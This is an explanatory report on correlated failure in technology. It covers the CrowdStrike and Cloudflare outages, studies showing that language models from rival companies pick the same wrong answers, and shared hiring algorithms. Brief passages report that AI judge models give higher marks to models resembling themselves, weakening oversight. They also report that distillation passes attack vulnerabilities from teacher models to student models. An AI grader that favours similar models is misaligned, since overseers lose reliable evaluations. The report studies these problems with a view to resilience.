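Manual fallback is the broadest of these protections because it does not require anyone to predict the cause of the failure. It is also a form of diversity, since people with paper forms do the job very differently from a computer. But it needs enough staff who still know how to work that way and who practise it.

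Staged release and rollback would have dealt with most of the 2024 outage at far lower cost than a second operating system. They offer much less protection against an attacker who finds an unknown flaw in software that everyone has already installed, because the attacker decides how many machines to hit and when. Geer and colleagues' case for different designs remains strongest against this kind of attack.

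### AI suppliers that only look separate

An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 had a similar cause. Cloudflare is an American company whose network sits between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks and unwanted bots. By its own account, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection model relied on. Cloudflare's systems automatically sent the file across the whole network, but it was too big for the software that read it. The software crashed, and websites around the world returned errors. Engineers at first suspected an attack but eventually restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. Recovery was much quicker than in 2024 because Cloudflare could still reach its own machines.

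ChatGPT and Claude come from rival companies, but both became unavailable to many users that day because both relied on Cloudflare. An office that paid for both services to have a backup could have lost them at the same time.

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen examined this problem in their November 2026 report, *The AI Resilience Challenge*. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the report's distinction between concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, as with Cloudflare. Correlation means that systems from different suppliers are alike enough to make similar mistakes. A correlated failure is harder to notice than an outage because every system is still running. *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (Netzwoche, 2026) notes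 that the pattern may become visible only when complaints, claims or lawsuits accumulate at different companies.

The report's evidence is thin. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and its example of shared technology is the CrowdStrike outage, which was not an AI failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is better evidence of what worries insurers, whose business depends on their customers' losses being largely independent. The researchers suggest that rising premiums and new exclusions could be early signs that AI risks are becoming unmanageable. There was little sign of new exclusions in August 2026, when insurers including QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply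 to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites.

Zurich recommends that companies trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, which would have revealed the shared reliance on Cloudflare. It also advises them to test whether they can override AI decisions, switch to another system or keep critical work going during a disruption. These steps are sensible even if correlated failures turn out to be rare.

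Switching AI models or providers may be harder than many companies assume. In a survey covered by heise online's *Companies massively underestimate their AI dependencies*, 57% of respondents said replacing a core AI model would require significant decoupling or a complete rebuild, and 56% said moving their central AI systems to another provider would take at least six months. During an outage lasting hours or days, many of these companies would have to work without AI unless they already had a second system running.

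## Whether different language models make different mistakes

Buying AI from two suppliers gives a company some protection against an outage at either one, but it protects against wrong answers only if the two suppliers' models tend to be wrong about different things. This is fairly easy to check, because developers and universities test hundreds of models on the same questions. The models' mistakes coincide much more often than random guessing would explain, and researchers disagree about why.

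### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options. Two good models agree on many questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

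When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions the average was 42%, against about 13% for random picking. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the random rate. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

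They then ran a regression to estimate how much various features of a pair add to this overlap. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. When two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 74%. When both models in a pair are wrong, two strong models from rival companies are therefore more likely to give the same wrong answer than two average models from one company. The strong models should still be wrong together less often, because each makes fewer mistakes.

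Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that also takes account of right answers and of how confident each model is in each option. They call it chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1.

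Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary check suggested that switching to an unusual architecture may not be enough to increase diversity.

The newest models in these two studies date from about the end of 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they still fail on some of the same problems. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted 2.3%. On a set of 63 hard programming problems,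 all 18 models tested failed on the same 5.

The mathematics figure may be too high. The best single model scored 84%, which is suspiciously low for a problem set that leading models could solve almost completely by early 2025. Chen notes that the automatic grading is sensitive to how a model presents its answer. A fault in the grading could make every model appear to fail at once.

### Models that mark other models' work

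Developers often have one model grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Mistakes that the two models share distort the grades. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and the model it grades is right on 60. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. The judge credits the model with the 55 but wrongly marks down the 5 that only the model got right. It also credits the model wherever both chose the same wrong option. If that happens on a third of the 15, as it would if both picked wrong options at random, the two errors cancel and the model scores 60. If it happens on 60% of them, the model scores 64. A model that is better than its judge is scored too low, because it loses marks for right answers on questions the judge got wrong. Kim and colleagues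 found both inflated and lowered scores in the HELM data, and the inflation was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Using a rival company's model as judge only partly solves the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since good models tend to resemble good judges. With accuracy held fixed, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version Llama had scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

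Similarity between two models also makes one less useful for training the other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes before training.

Evaluators sometimes use a panel of judges instead of one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates how many independent judges such a panel is worth with a standard formula:

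effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of its nine judges, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be worth less than 2.6 independent judges, for the same reason that adding similar checkers never gets the miss rate below a floor. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

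Evaluators who treat judges' votes as independent will be too sure of their results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is worth about 3.5 independent votes. In samples of 100 comparisons between a better and a worse answer, counting every vote as separate evidence gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples. Counting each comparison only once reduced this to 52%.

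### How much agreement is too much

All these figures compare the models' agreement with an assumed rate for independent models, and that rate is open to question. Assuming that independent models pick wrong answers at random underestimates how often they would agree, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. If one wrong option on every HELM question attracted three-quarters of the models that failed, and the other two attracted an eighth each, two failing models would agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of the time. Kim's team observed almost exactly this rate, which could arise without any connection between the models beyond the question itself.

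Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined this problem on the same two leaderboards. (Nikhil Garg had also worked on the Kim study.) They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the probability of a correct response depends on both the test-taker and the question:

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

In this formula, θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these values separately for every answer option, so that a tempting wrong option also counts as a kind of difficulty. After they accounted for difficulty in this way, most of the excess agreement between models' errors disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Eckhardt and Lee described the same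 effect in separately written programs, where some inputs are hard for all of them.

A second experiment cast doubt on the reassuring reading of this result. The method has no independent measure of how hard each question is, so it estimates difficulty from the models' own failures. When Jo and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's models alone, it found almost no excess agreement, even though those models probably have a great deal in common. Once they added other companies' models, OpenAI's began to look alike. If every model in a test has the same blind spot, the questions in that blind spot look hard, so the method is least able to detect a monoculture when the monoculture is complete. The paper also proves that a flexible enough account of model ability and question difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

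Jo and colleagues could not settle whether the HELM models form a monoculture. The Hugging Face data gave clearer evidence. Models there fell into two clusters that did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. The clusters better matched the models' origins, such as their contributor and model family. The researchers concluded that some of the monoculture among the Hugging Face models is real.

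Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, made a similar adjustment on a larger scale, with 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between pairs was 0.498. After adjustment for difficulty, the median correlation between their remaining errors was −0.018. The two measures use different scales, but zero means independence on both. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, so Zinner also put 1,500 new questions to ten models. This time a small excess of 0.068 remained.

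Zinner rightly concludes that high agreement alone is no evidence of a hidden monoculture. But because the estimates of difficulty came from the models, the near-zero median can't rule out a flaw common to all of them. It is better evidence against the possibility that models typically share flaws with only some of their rivals. Giving the same questions to people would help separate what is hard for everyone from what is hard only for language models, although, as Jo and colleagues point out, someone would have to decide which people to use.

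Goel and colleagues asked why models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. They dismissed question difficulty as an explanation because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Even if difficulty matters little to that trend, it could still explain much of the overall overlap in mistakes.

### Why the cause decides the remedy

This dispute may seem of little practical importance to someone relying on the answer. If a pharmacist asks three models whether two drugs interact and all three give the same wrong answer, the pharmacist may harm a patient whether the question was inherently hard or the models had learned from the same mistaken web page. The explanation changes neither the chance that the models fail together nor the damage that results.

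But the pharmacist needs to know the cause to prevent the next failure. If the question was hard, a fourth model of similar ability will probably get it wrong too, and the pharmacist needs a stronger model, a reference book or an expert. If the models had all learned the same error, one with different training data might well catch it, so diversity among models is worthwhile only in this second case.

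The causes of shared failures vary, as the hardest questions in a test of Colombian law show. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Among the ten questions that the most models got wrong, two depended on the text of an official resolution that the models had not been given. One depended on a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for their training data. In two others the right answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid in favour of something more specific. Another question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Of these causes, only the tendency to avoid "both" or "none" looks like a weakness that a different kind of model might lack. Attaching the resolution, giving the models access to recent rulings and correcting the faulty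 question would deal with the rest, however many models were in use.

The user's input can also make models fail together. In one of Zinner's stress tests, severely conflicting instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common. Zinner had predicted that drawing on different sources of evidence would make failures more independent than replacing one model with another would. In both tests of this prediction, replacing the model helped more, but each replacement changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using another company's model.

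### What voting achieves

A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because models that fail tend to choose the same wrong option, which they did 87% of the time on average.

The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and the vote was more accurate than 11 of them. Someone who did not know which model was best in Colombian law would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. But the models' shared mistakes made the vote less accurate. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

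Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group as a whole "knows" the answer. The figure is weak evidence for this, because fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one correct guess 98.7% of the time. Chen points out that the share of questions on which at least one model is right sets a ceiling on the accuracy of any method that chooses among the models' answers, including voting. But the ceiling is informative only if lucky guesses are rare. The table compares the Colombian result with three of Chen's.

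| Task | Form of answer | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (15 models) | Four options | 90.5% | 98.4% |
| Graduate-level science (52 models) | Four options | 84.6% | 100% |
| Mathematics (67 models) | Open | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming (18 models) | Open | 82.5% | 92.1% |

Chen directly tested the effect of guessing by asking 79 of the science questions again without the answer options. At least one model had answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form, but there were 10 that no model got right when the models had to write their own answers. People seldom give an AI system four options to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make joint failure look rarer than it is in ordinary use.

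Voting among models works badly when they differ a lot in quality. Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a group of 15 models. On a harder set of questions, the vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member of the trio, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity did help among models of similar accuracy. Three different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three attempts by the best one, a modest improvement.

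A panel can be useful even when it is equivalent to only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, that checks online shops' product data. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges by the formula for effective votes, yet it outperformed each of them. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

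Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit as voting. In Fermi estimation, people or models make rough guesses at quantities they can't look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 small models had a correlation of about 0.65 after the influence of extreme values was limited. Averaging 15 equally accurate models with that correlation would reduce the typical error by about 18%, compared with 74% if their errors were independent.

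Agreement is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts by the same model at each question. When GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. In a smaller, exploratory check, some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. People are therefore likely to put too much confidence in a second opinion that matches the first.

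### Weaknesses passed on by training

Distillation is one reason models from different developers may share weaknesses. It means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This can give the student abilities with far less effort than it took to develop them in the teacher. For example, DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A student can pick up its teacher's weaknesses along with its skills, so several students of one teacher may have the same weaknesses.

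Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much models' weaknesses to deliberate attacks overlap. They asked how many different attacks it would take to defeat most of a group of models, with fewer attacks indicating more overlap. Groups of models distilled from R1, and others trained on text attributed to Claude, appeared more vulnerable collectively than the models they started from.

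In a small experiment with image-recognition models, distillation made the group easier to defeat as a whole, although each model was about as robust as before. Testing models one at a time, as safety evaluators usually do, would not have revealed the change. The study did not test whether ordinary mistakes pass from teacher to student in the same way. But a buyer who wants models with different weaknesses has reason to ask what each one learned from, as well as who sells it.

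### Predicting which models will fail together

Whether two models come from the same developer only weakly predicts whether they make the same mistakes. Chen, Kim's team and *SynthAVE* all found somewhat more overlap within model families than between them, but the Fermi study found no clear difference. Zinner grouped models by their pattern of failures, and the groups matched the list of developers no better than chance. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet, and the strongest four models, from four companies, formed a cluster of their own. Accuracy is a better predictor. The most accurate models are the most likely to share mistakes, which is awkward because they are also the ones people most want to use.

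Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared mistakes from how models write. They collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, and used file compression to compare them. A compression program saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less room when compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

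(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together are at a distance of 0.6. Part of this distance reflects only how often each character occurs. Tieman and Markou removed that part by scrambling the characters, measuring the distance again and subtracting the portion attributable to the scrambled texts. They call the remainder "inferred generative-process diversity", meaning a difference in the processes that produced the texts.

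They then compared this distance with how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. They estimated chance agreement for each question from the other models' answers, so a wrong answer that was common across all the models did not count as a link between the pair. Shared failure above chance was 48% lower in the most distant pairs than in the most similar ones (0.086 compared with 0.167). Similarity of meaning, which is what people reading the answers would notice, had almost no relationship with shared failure.

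The rank correlation was negative on all ten tests after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it averaged only −0.22. That would be useful for shortlisting models to combine, but not for guaranteeing that a particular pair will fail independently. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether groups of models chosen this way perform better.

Chen proves that measures comparing models two at a time also cannot determine how often three or more models will all fail. For example, three models might face four equally common questions. In one scenario, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In another, none fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both scenarios, every model fails on half the questions and every pair fails together on a quarter, as if their failures were independent. But all three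 fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first scenario and on none in the second.

The alternative is to measure joint failure directly. An organisation can give every model it is considering a few hundred questions from its own work, with known answers, and count the questions that all of them get wrong. This does not require knowing why the models fail together, but it gives only a rough estimate. Chen's 17 joint failures in 330 mathematics problems are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 8%, and finding no joint failures in 130 science questions is still compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

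## Employers who hire with the same algorithm

Many large employers screen job applicants with software, often bought from the same vendors. Creel and Hellman (2022) note in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that over a third of the hundred largest American companies used one product, HireVue. Employers with the same vendor may still rank applicants differently, because the vendor may adapt its software to each client. But employers who share a ranking compete for the same people, so one employer's choice affects who is left for the others.

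### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human screener or with a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the screeners, who make independent mistakes, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

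Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A screener ranks the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two applicants and miss the outstanding one 15% of the time. If each firm uses its own screener, the firm that hires first misses the outstanding applicant 40% of the time. In those cases, the second firm chooses between that applicant and an ordinary one, and its screener gets this wrong 30% of the time. Both firms therefore miss the outstanding applicant 40% × 30%, or 12%, of the time.

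The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses a screener | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a screener | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm improves its chance of finding the outstanding applicant by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% when both use screeners. Together, the firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a screener, because they then find the outstanding applicant 91% of the time. But the firm with the screener would always want to switch to the algorithm.

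Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, however good the screeners are at two firms that hire one after the other, there is a better algorithm that both firms will adopt even though both would be better off without it. The first condition is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either list is better on average than the next one down. This makes a fresh ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. The second condition is that this firm does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

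Sharing the algorithm does harm only if its advantage over separate screeners isn't too large. In the example, sharing would beat using two screeners if the algorithm ranked the outstanding applicant last less than 12% of the time. Whether the conditions for harm hold also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. They always hold with three applicants and normally distributed errors. In Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. With fifteen applicants and a third kind of error, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

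Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated small losses, about 4% in a case with three applicants and 0.2% in a case with three firms. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) has since proved that, with any number of firms and sources of advice, the firms' free choices produce at least half the total value of hires that the best arrangement would. The proof divides the people hired in the best arrangement into those whom some other firm has already hired, whose value is not lost, and those whom a firm could still get by changing its source of advice. One group or the other accounts for at least half the value, and a firm that could gain by changing would already have done so.

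The result assumes that every source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. Without an assumption like this, the loss has no limit. Robert Kleinberg's team find the result reassuring, although losing half the value would be a disaster for most employers. The typical loss is probably much smaller. In the example, the firms find the outstanding applicant 85% of the time, compared with a best possible figure of 91%.

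### Shut out by every employer

Creel and Hellman's objection is about applicants. They argue that managers who interview only people with purple shoelaces do not wrong the people they turn away, however silly the rule. But if most employers in an industry use the same algorithm, with an equally silly rule, the same people lose most of their opportunities at once, which needs a justification. An algorithm could pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still do this to particular individuals.

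Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this "outcome homogenisation". Their measure, like Ghanem's, divides the actual rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and their errors are independent, all three will reject 0.8% of those applicants. If all three actually reject 4%, the ratio is 5.

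To find out what raises the ratio, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on American census records to predict whether people had jobs, health insurance and incomes above a certain level. They trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records. In this and two other datasets, models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, though each was no less accurate. In the census data, the shared failures fell on particular individuals much more than on racial groups, so an auditor who only compares groups could miss them.

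Sharing a base model had no such consistent effect. In a test with photographs, models that started from the same base model failed together less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. None of these experiments involved real hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) notes that most research on hiring algorithms concerns employers' interests, and little is known about the effect on applicants.

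Kim and colleagues ran a more realistic hiring simulation, using real résumés. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms each chose interviewees independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model's ratings, about 20% got none.

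That comparison makes the language models look worse than they are, because some of the résumés were a poor fit for the job and every firm was right to reject them. If all 20 firms had used a single model, they would have interviewed the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% would have got no interview. Choosing among different models therefore prevented most of this exclusion, even though the models' errors are correlated.

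Hiring differs from interviewing, however, because vacancies are limited. Peng and Garg (2023) point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that with 500 vacancies and 1,000 applicants, 500 people will go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. When firms share an algorithm, the applicants with the highest scores get offers from all of them but can accept only one, so the firms have to lower their threshold until they fill their vacancies. In the model, everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets it at the firm they like best, so applicants are better off on average.

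Under monoculture, the same number of applicants are excluded as when firms judge separately, but more of the exclusions are mistakes. When firms judge separately, an applicant needs a high score from only one of them. Suppose each firm's estimate of an applicant can be too high or too low by up to half a point. With 25 firms, nearly every applicant will have at least one estimate that is almost half a point too high. Applicants' best scores are therefore inflated by similar amounts, which leaves them in nearly the right order, so the firms together hire almost exclusively the best people. With a single shared estimate, some applicants are overrated by every firm and others are underrated by every firm, so weaker applicants can be hired ahead of better ones.

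This result holds only if extreme errors are rare. If firms occasionally overrate someone wildly, having many firms mainly gives more applicants a chance to be hired by mistake. Peng and Garg showed in later work that, in that case, hiring becomes close to random as the number of firms grows.

Kim's team also simulated a job market with one vacancy per firm, and the results mostly matched the theory. When all the firms used the same model, applicants got jobs they liked better and the firms hired fewer of the best applicants. But the firms did best when they used the latest models from five companies. These models were more correlated than a random mix but also more accurate, and in this test accuracy mattered more than diversity.

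### The case for one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) offer the fullest defence of monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They accept that the number of jobs is roughly fixed, and doubt that more interviews help applicants much unless they change who is hired. They also note that even under monoculture, an applicant rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because the runner-up at one firm may be the best person left for the next.

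Separate algorithms can protect minority groups, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to all be biased against it. But Hedden and Raghavan argue that when firms use separate algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any list. Someone who comes second on every list gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts some group or other at the very bottom, separate algorithms are safer. If none does, a single algorithm will always leave someone from each group with a job, while separate ones might not.

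Another version of the objection is that a single algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm takes account of things that change, such as recent work and new qualifications. That answer does not help someone whose low score has a lasting and irrelevant cause. They mention Kyle Behm, an applicant rejected by employer after employer using the same test, which had apparently detected a mental health condition. The test did not reduce the number of jobs, but Behm still had a complaint, and the fact that someone else got the job does not answer it.

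Their reply also depends on places being limited. If insurers can cover everyone they accept, a flaw they share can increase the number of people who go without insurance. They acknowledge that even in hiring, firms that all pursue the same few applicants may fail to fill some vacancies.

Both monoculture and separate algorithms face objections about agency, meaning people's ability to improve their own prospects. Under monoculture, a rejected applicant may have little to gain from trying elsewhere. But separate algorithms reward people who are able to apply to more places. In Kim's simulation, applicants who sent 30 applications instead of one were about seven times as likely to get a job if firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same model. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, but with several, an applicant may still do better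 by gaming one firm's algorithm than by becoming a better candidate. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that agency is not a reason to prefer either system.

They grant that several algorithms gather more information than one of equal quality. They also think several algorithms explore more, trying options whose value is still uncertain, and consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options, and each person picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. Separate groups that don't see one another's results are less likely to all abandon it.

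Employers have to explore to some extent, since they cannot all hire the same favourite. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate algorithms still did better than a single shared one of the same quality. A shared algorithm could be designed to explore by giving extra credit to applicants whose quality is uncertain, but an employer may not want to risk hiring one of them so that other employers can learn from the result.

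### One ensemble for everyone

To address the information problem, Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, in which every firm uses the average of all the algorithms' scores. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, the ensemble led to slightly better hires than separate algorithms, and both led to better hires than an ordinary shared algorithm. The ensemble does better because every decision draws on all the firms' information. In the simulations of exploration, it led to much better hires than separate algorithms and produced about as much information for future hiring.

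These simulations assume that the algorithms make independent errors. But when Kim's team compared language models' résumé ratings with human ones, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This is about as high as in the Fermi estimates, so averaging would help much less than the simulations suggest. Correlated errors also weaken the case for separate algorithms, as Hedden and Raghavan point out.

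It is not obvious who would run the ensemble. A vendor would have to persuade rival employers to share the assessments they pay for to gain an advantage over one another in hiring. If every employer received the average, they would have little reason to keep paying for their own assessments, and the ensemble would gradually lose the independent information that made it accurate. A government agency could force employers to contribute, but it would influence who gets work across a whole industry by deciding how much each assessment counts.

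Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that an ensemble is practical. One algorithm may use a personality test and another an applicant's social media posts, and collecting all the data for every applicant may cost more than it is worth. If an ensemble is impractical, they expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This is plausible, but a firm that finds them is no longer relying on the shared algorithm. The argument therefore supports leaving employers free to choose different hiring methods, which is most of what critics of monoculture want.

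An ensemble would also be a single point of failure. It reduces the effect of mistakes in any one algorithm, but not of mistakes in the software that combines the algorithms' scores. If that software treated a missing personality test as a score of zero, everyone who had not taken the test would drop down every employer's list, however highly the other algorithms rated them. An attacker who altered the combined scores would also affect every employer. The operator could release changes to a few employers first, as CrowdStrike now does with its updates. Employers could also keep their own algorithms as a backup, but they would then be paying for both those algorithms and the ensemble.

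### Training models to make different mistakes

A single developer might instead train several models that fail on different people, and give each employer its own. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when this is possible with a single set of data. The aim is for each model to be accurate, with only a small chance that all of them are wrong about the same person.

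Training a model often involves random choices, and retraining on the same data with new random choices may avoid errors that the original choices caused. It does not help with errors caused by the data. Suppose one in a thousand applicants is well qualified but has had an unusual career. A set of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including no one like this, in which case every model trained on it may reject all such applicants. With 5,000 past applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that cases like this require more data, whatever the training method.

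The safest approach is to train each model on its own independent data. If each is wrong about a particular person with probability q, all k models are wrong with probability qᵏ. The paper also shows that retraining on the same data works for methods that are "replicable", which roughly means that their predictions seldom depend on which sample of data they received. Given the same random choices and two different samples, such a method makes the same prediction about a person with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one-half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples,

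P(all k models wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, three retrained models are all wrong at most 0.8% of the time for at least 90% of samples. Three models trained on independent data would all be wrong about 0.01% of the time. A method known for its consistency can still produce varied models because it makes new random choices each time. However, replicable methods need so much data that giving each model its own data usually requires less.

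A developer who cannot get more data can split the existing data in half and train a separate model on each half. This can lead to fewer joint errors than training one model on all the data and using it twice, even if each of the two models is less accurate. The census experiment fits this result, since models trained on separate records had fewer failures in common. But the proof assumes that the model could learn a rule that gets every case right, which is unlikely in hiring, where employers disagree about who is qualified.

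### The cost in accuracy and in detecting bias

Using separate algorithms can reduce accuracy in two ways. A developer who divides the data has less to train each model on, and an employer who picks an unusual model just to differ from others may pick a worse one. Employers as a group can still be better off, as in the example with two screeners, but the employer who uses the less accurate method bears the loss in accuracy while its rivals share the benefit.

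Separate algorithms also make bias harder to detect. When every employer uses the same ranking, a regulator can examine it directly, and one correction fixes it everywhere. When employers use different rankings, who gets a job depends on how the rankings interact and on which firm hires first. Hedden and Raghavan count this as an advantage of monoculture. But a biased shared algorithm affects applicants everywhere until someone notices, whereas the level of bias varies a good deal among human employers. Bommasani's team cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one.

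New York City requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied the combined effect of several firms using the same algorithm. An audit of a single employer cannot identify people whom every employer rejects. To find them, an auditor would have to follow the same applicants across employers, using personal records that employers may be unwilling or legally unable to share.

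## Banks and funds that use the same AI suppliers

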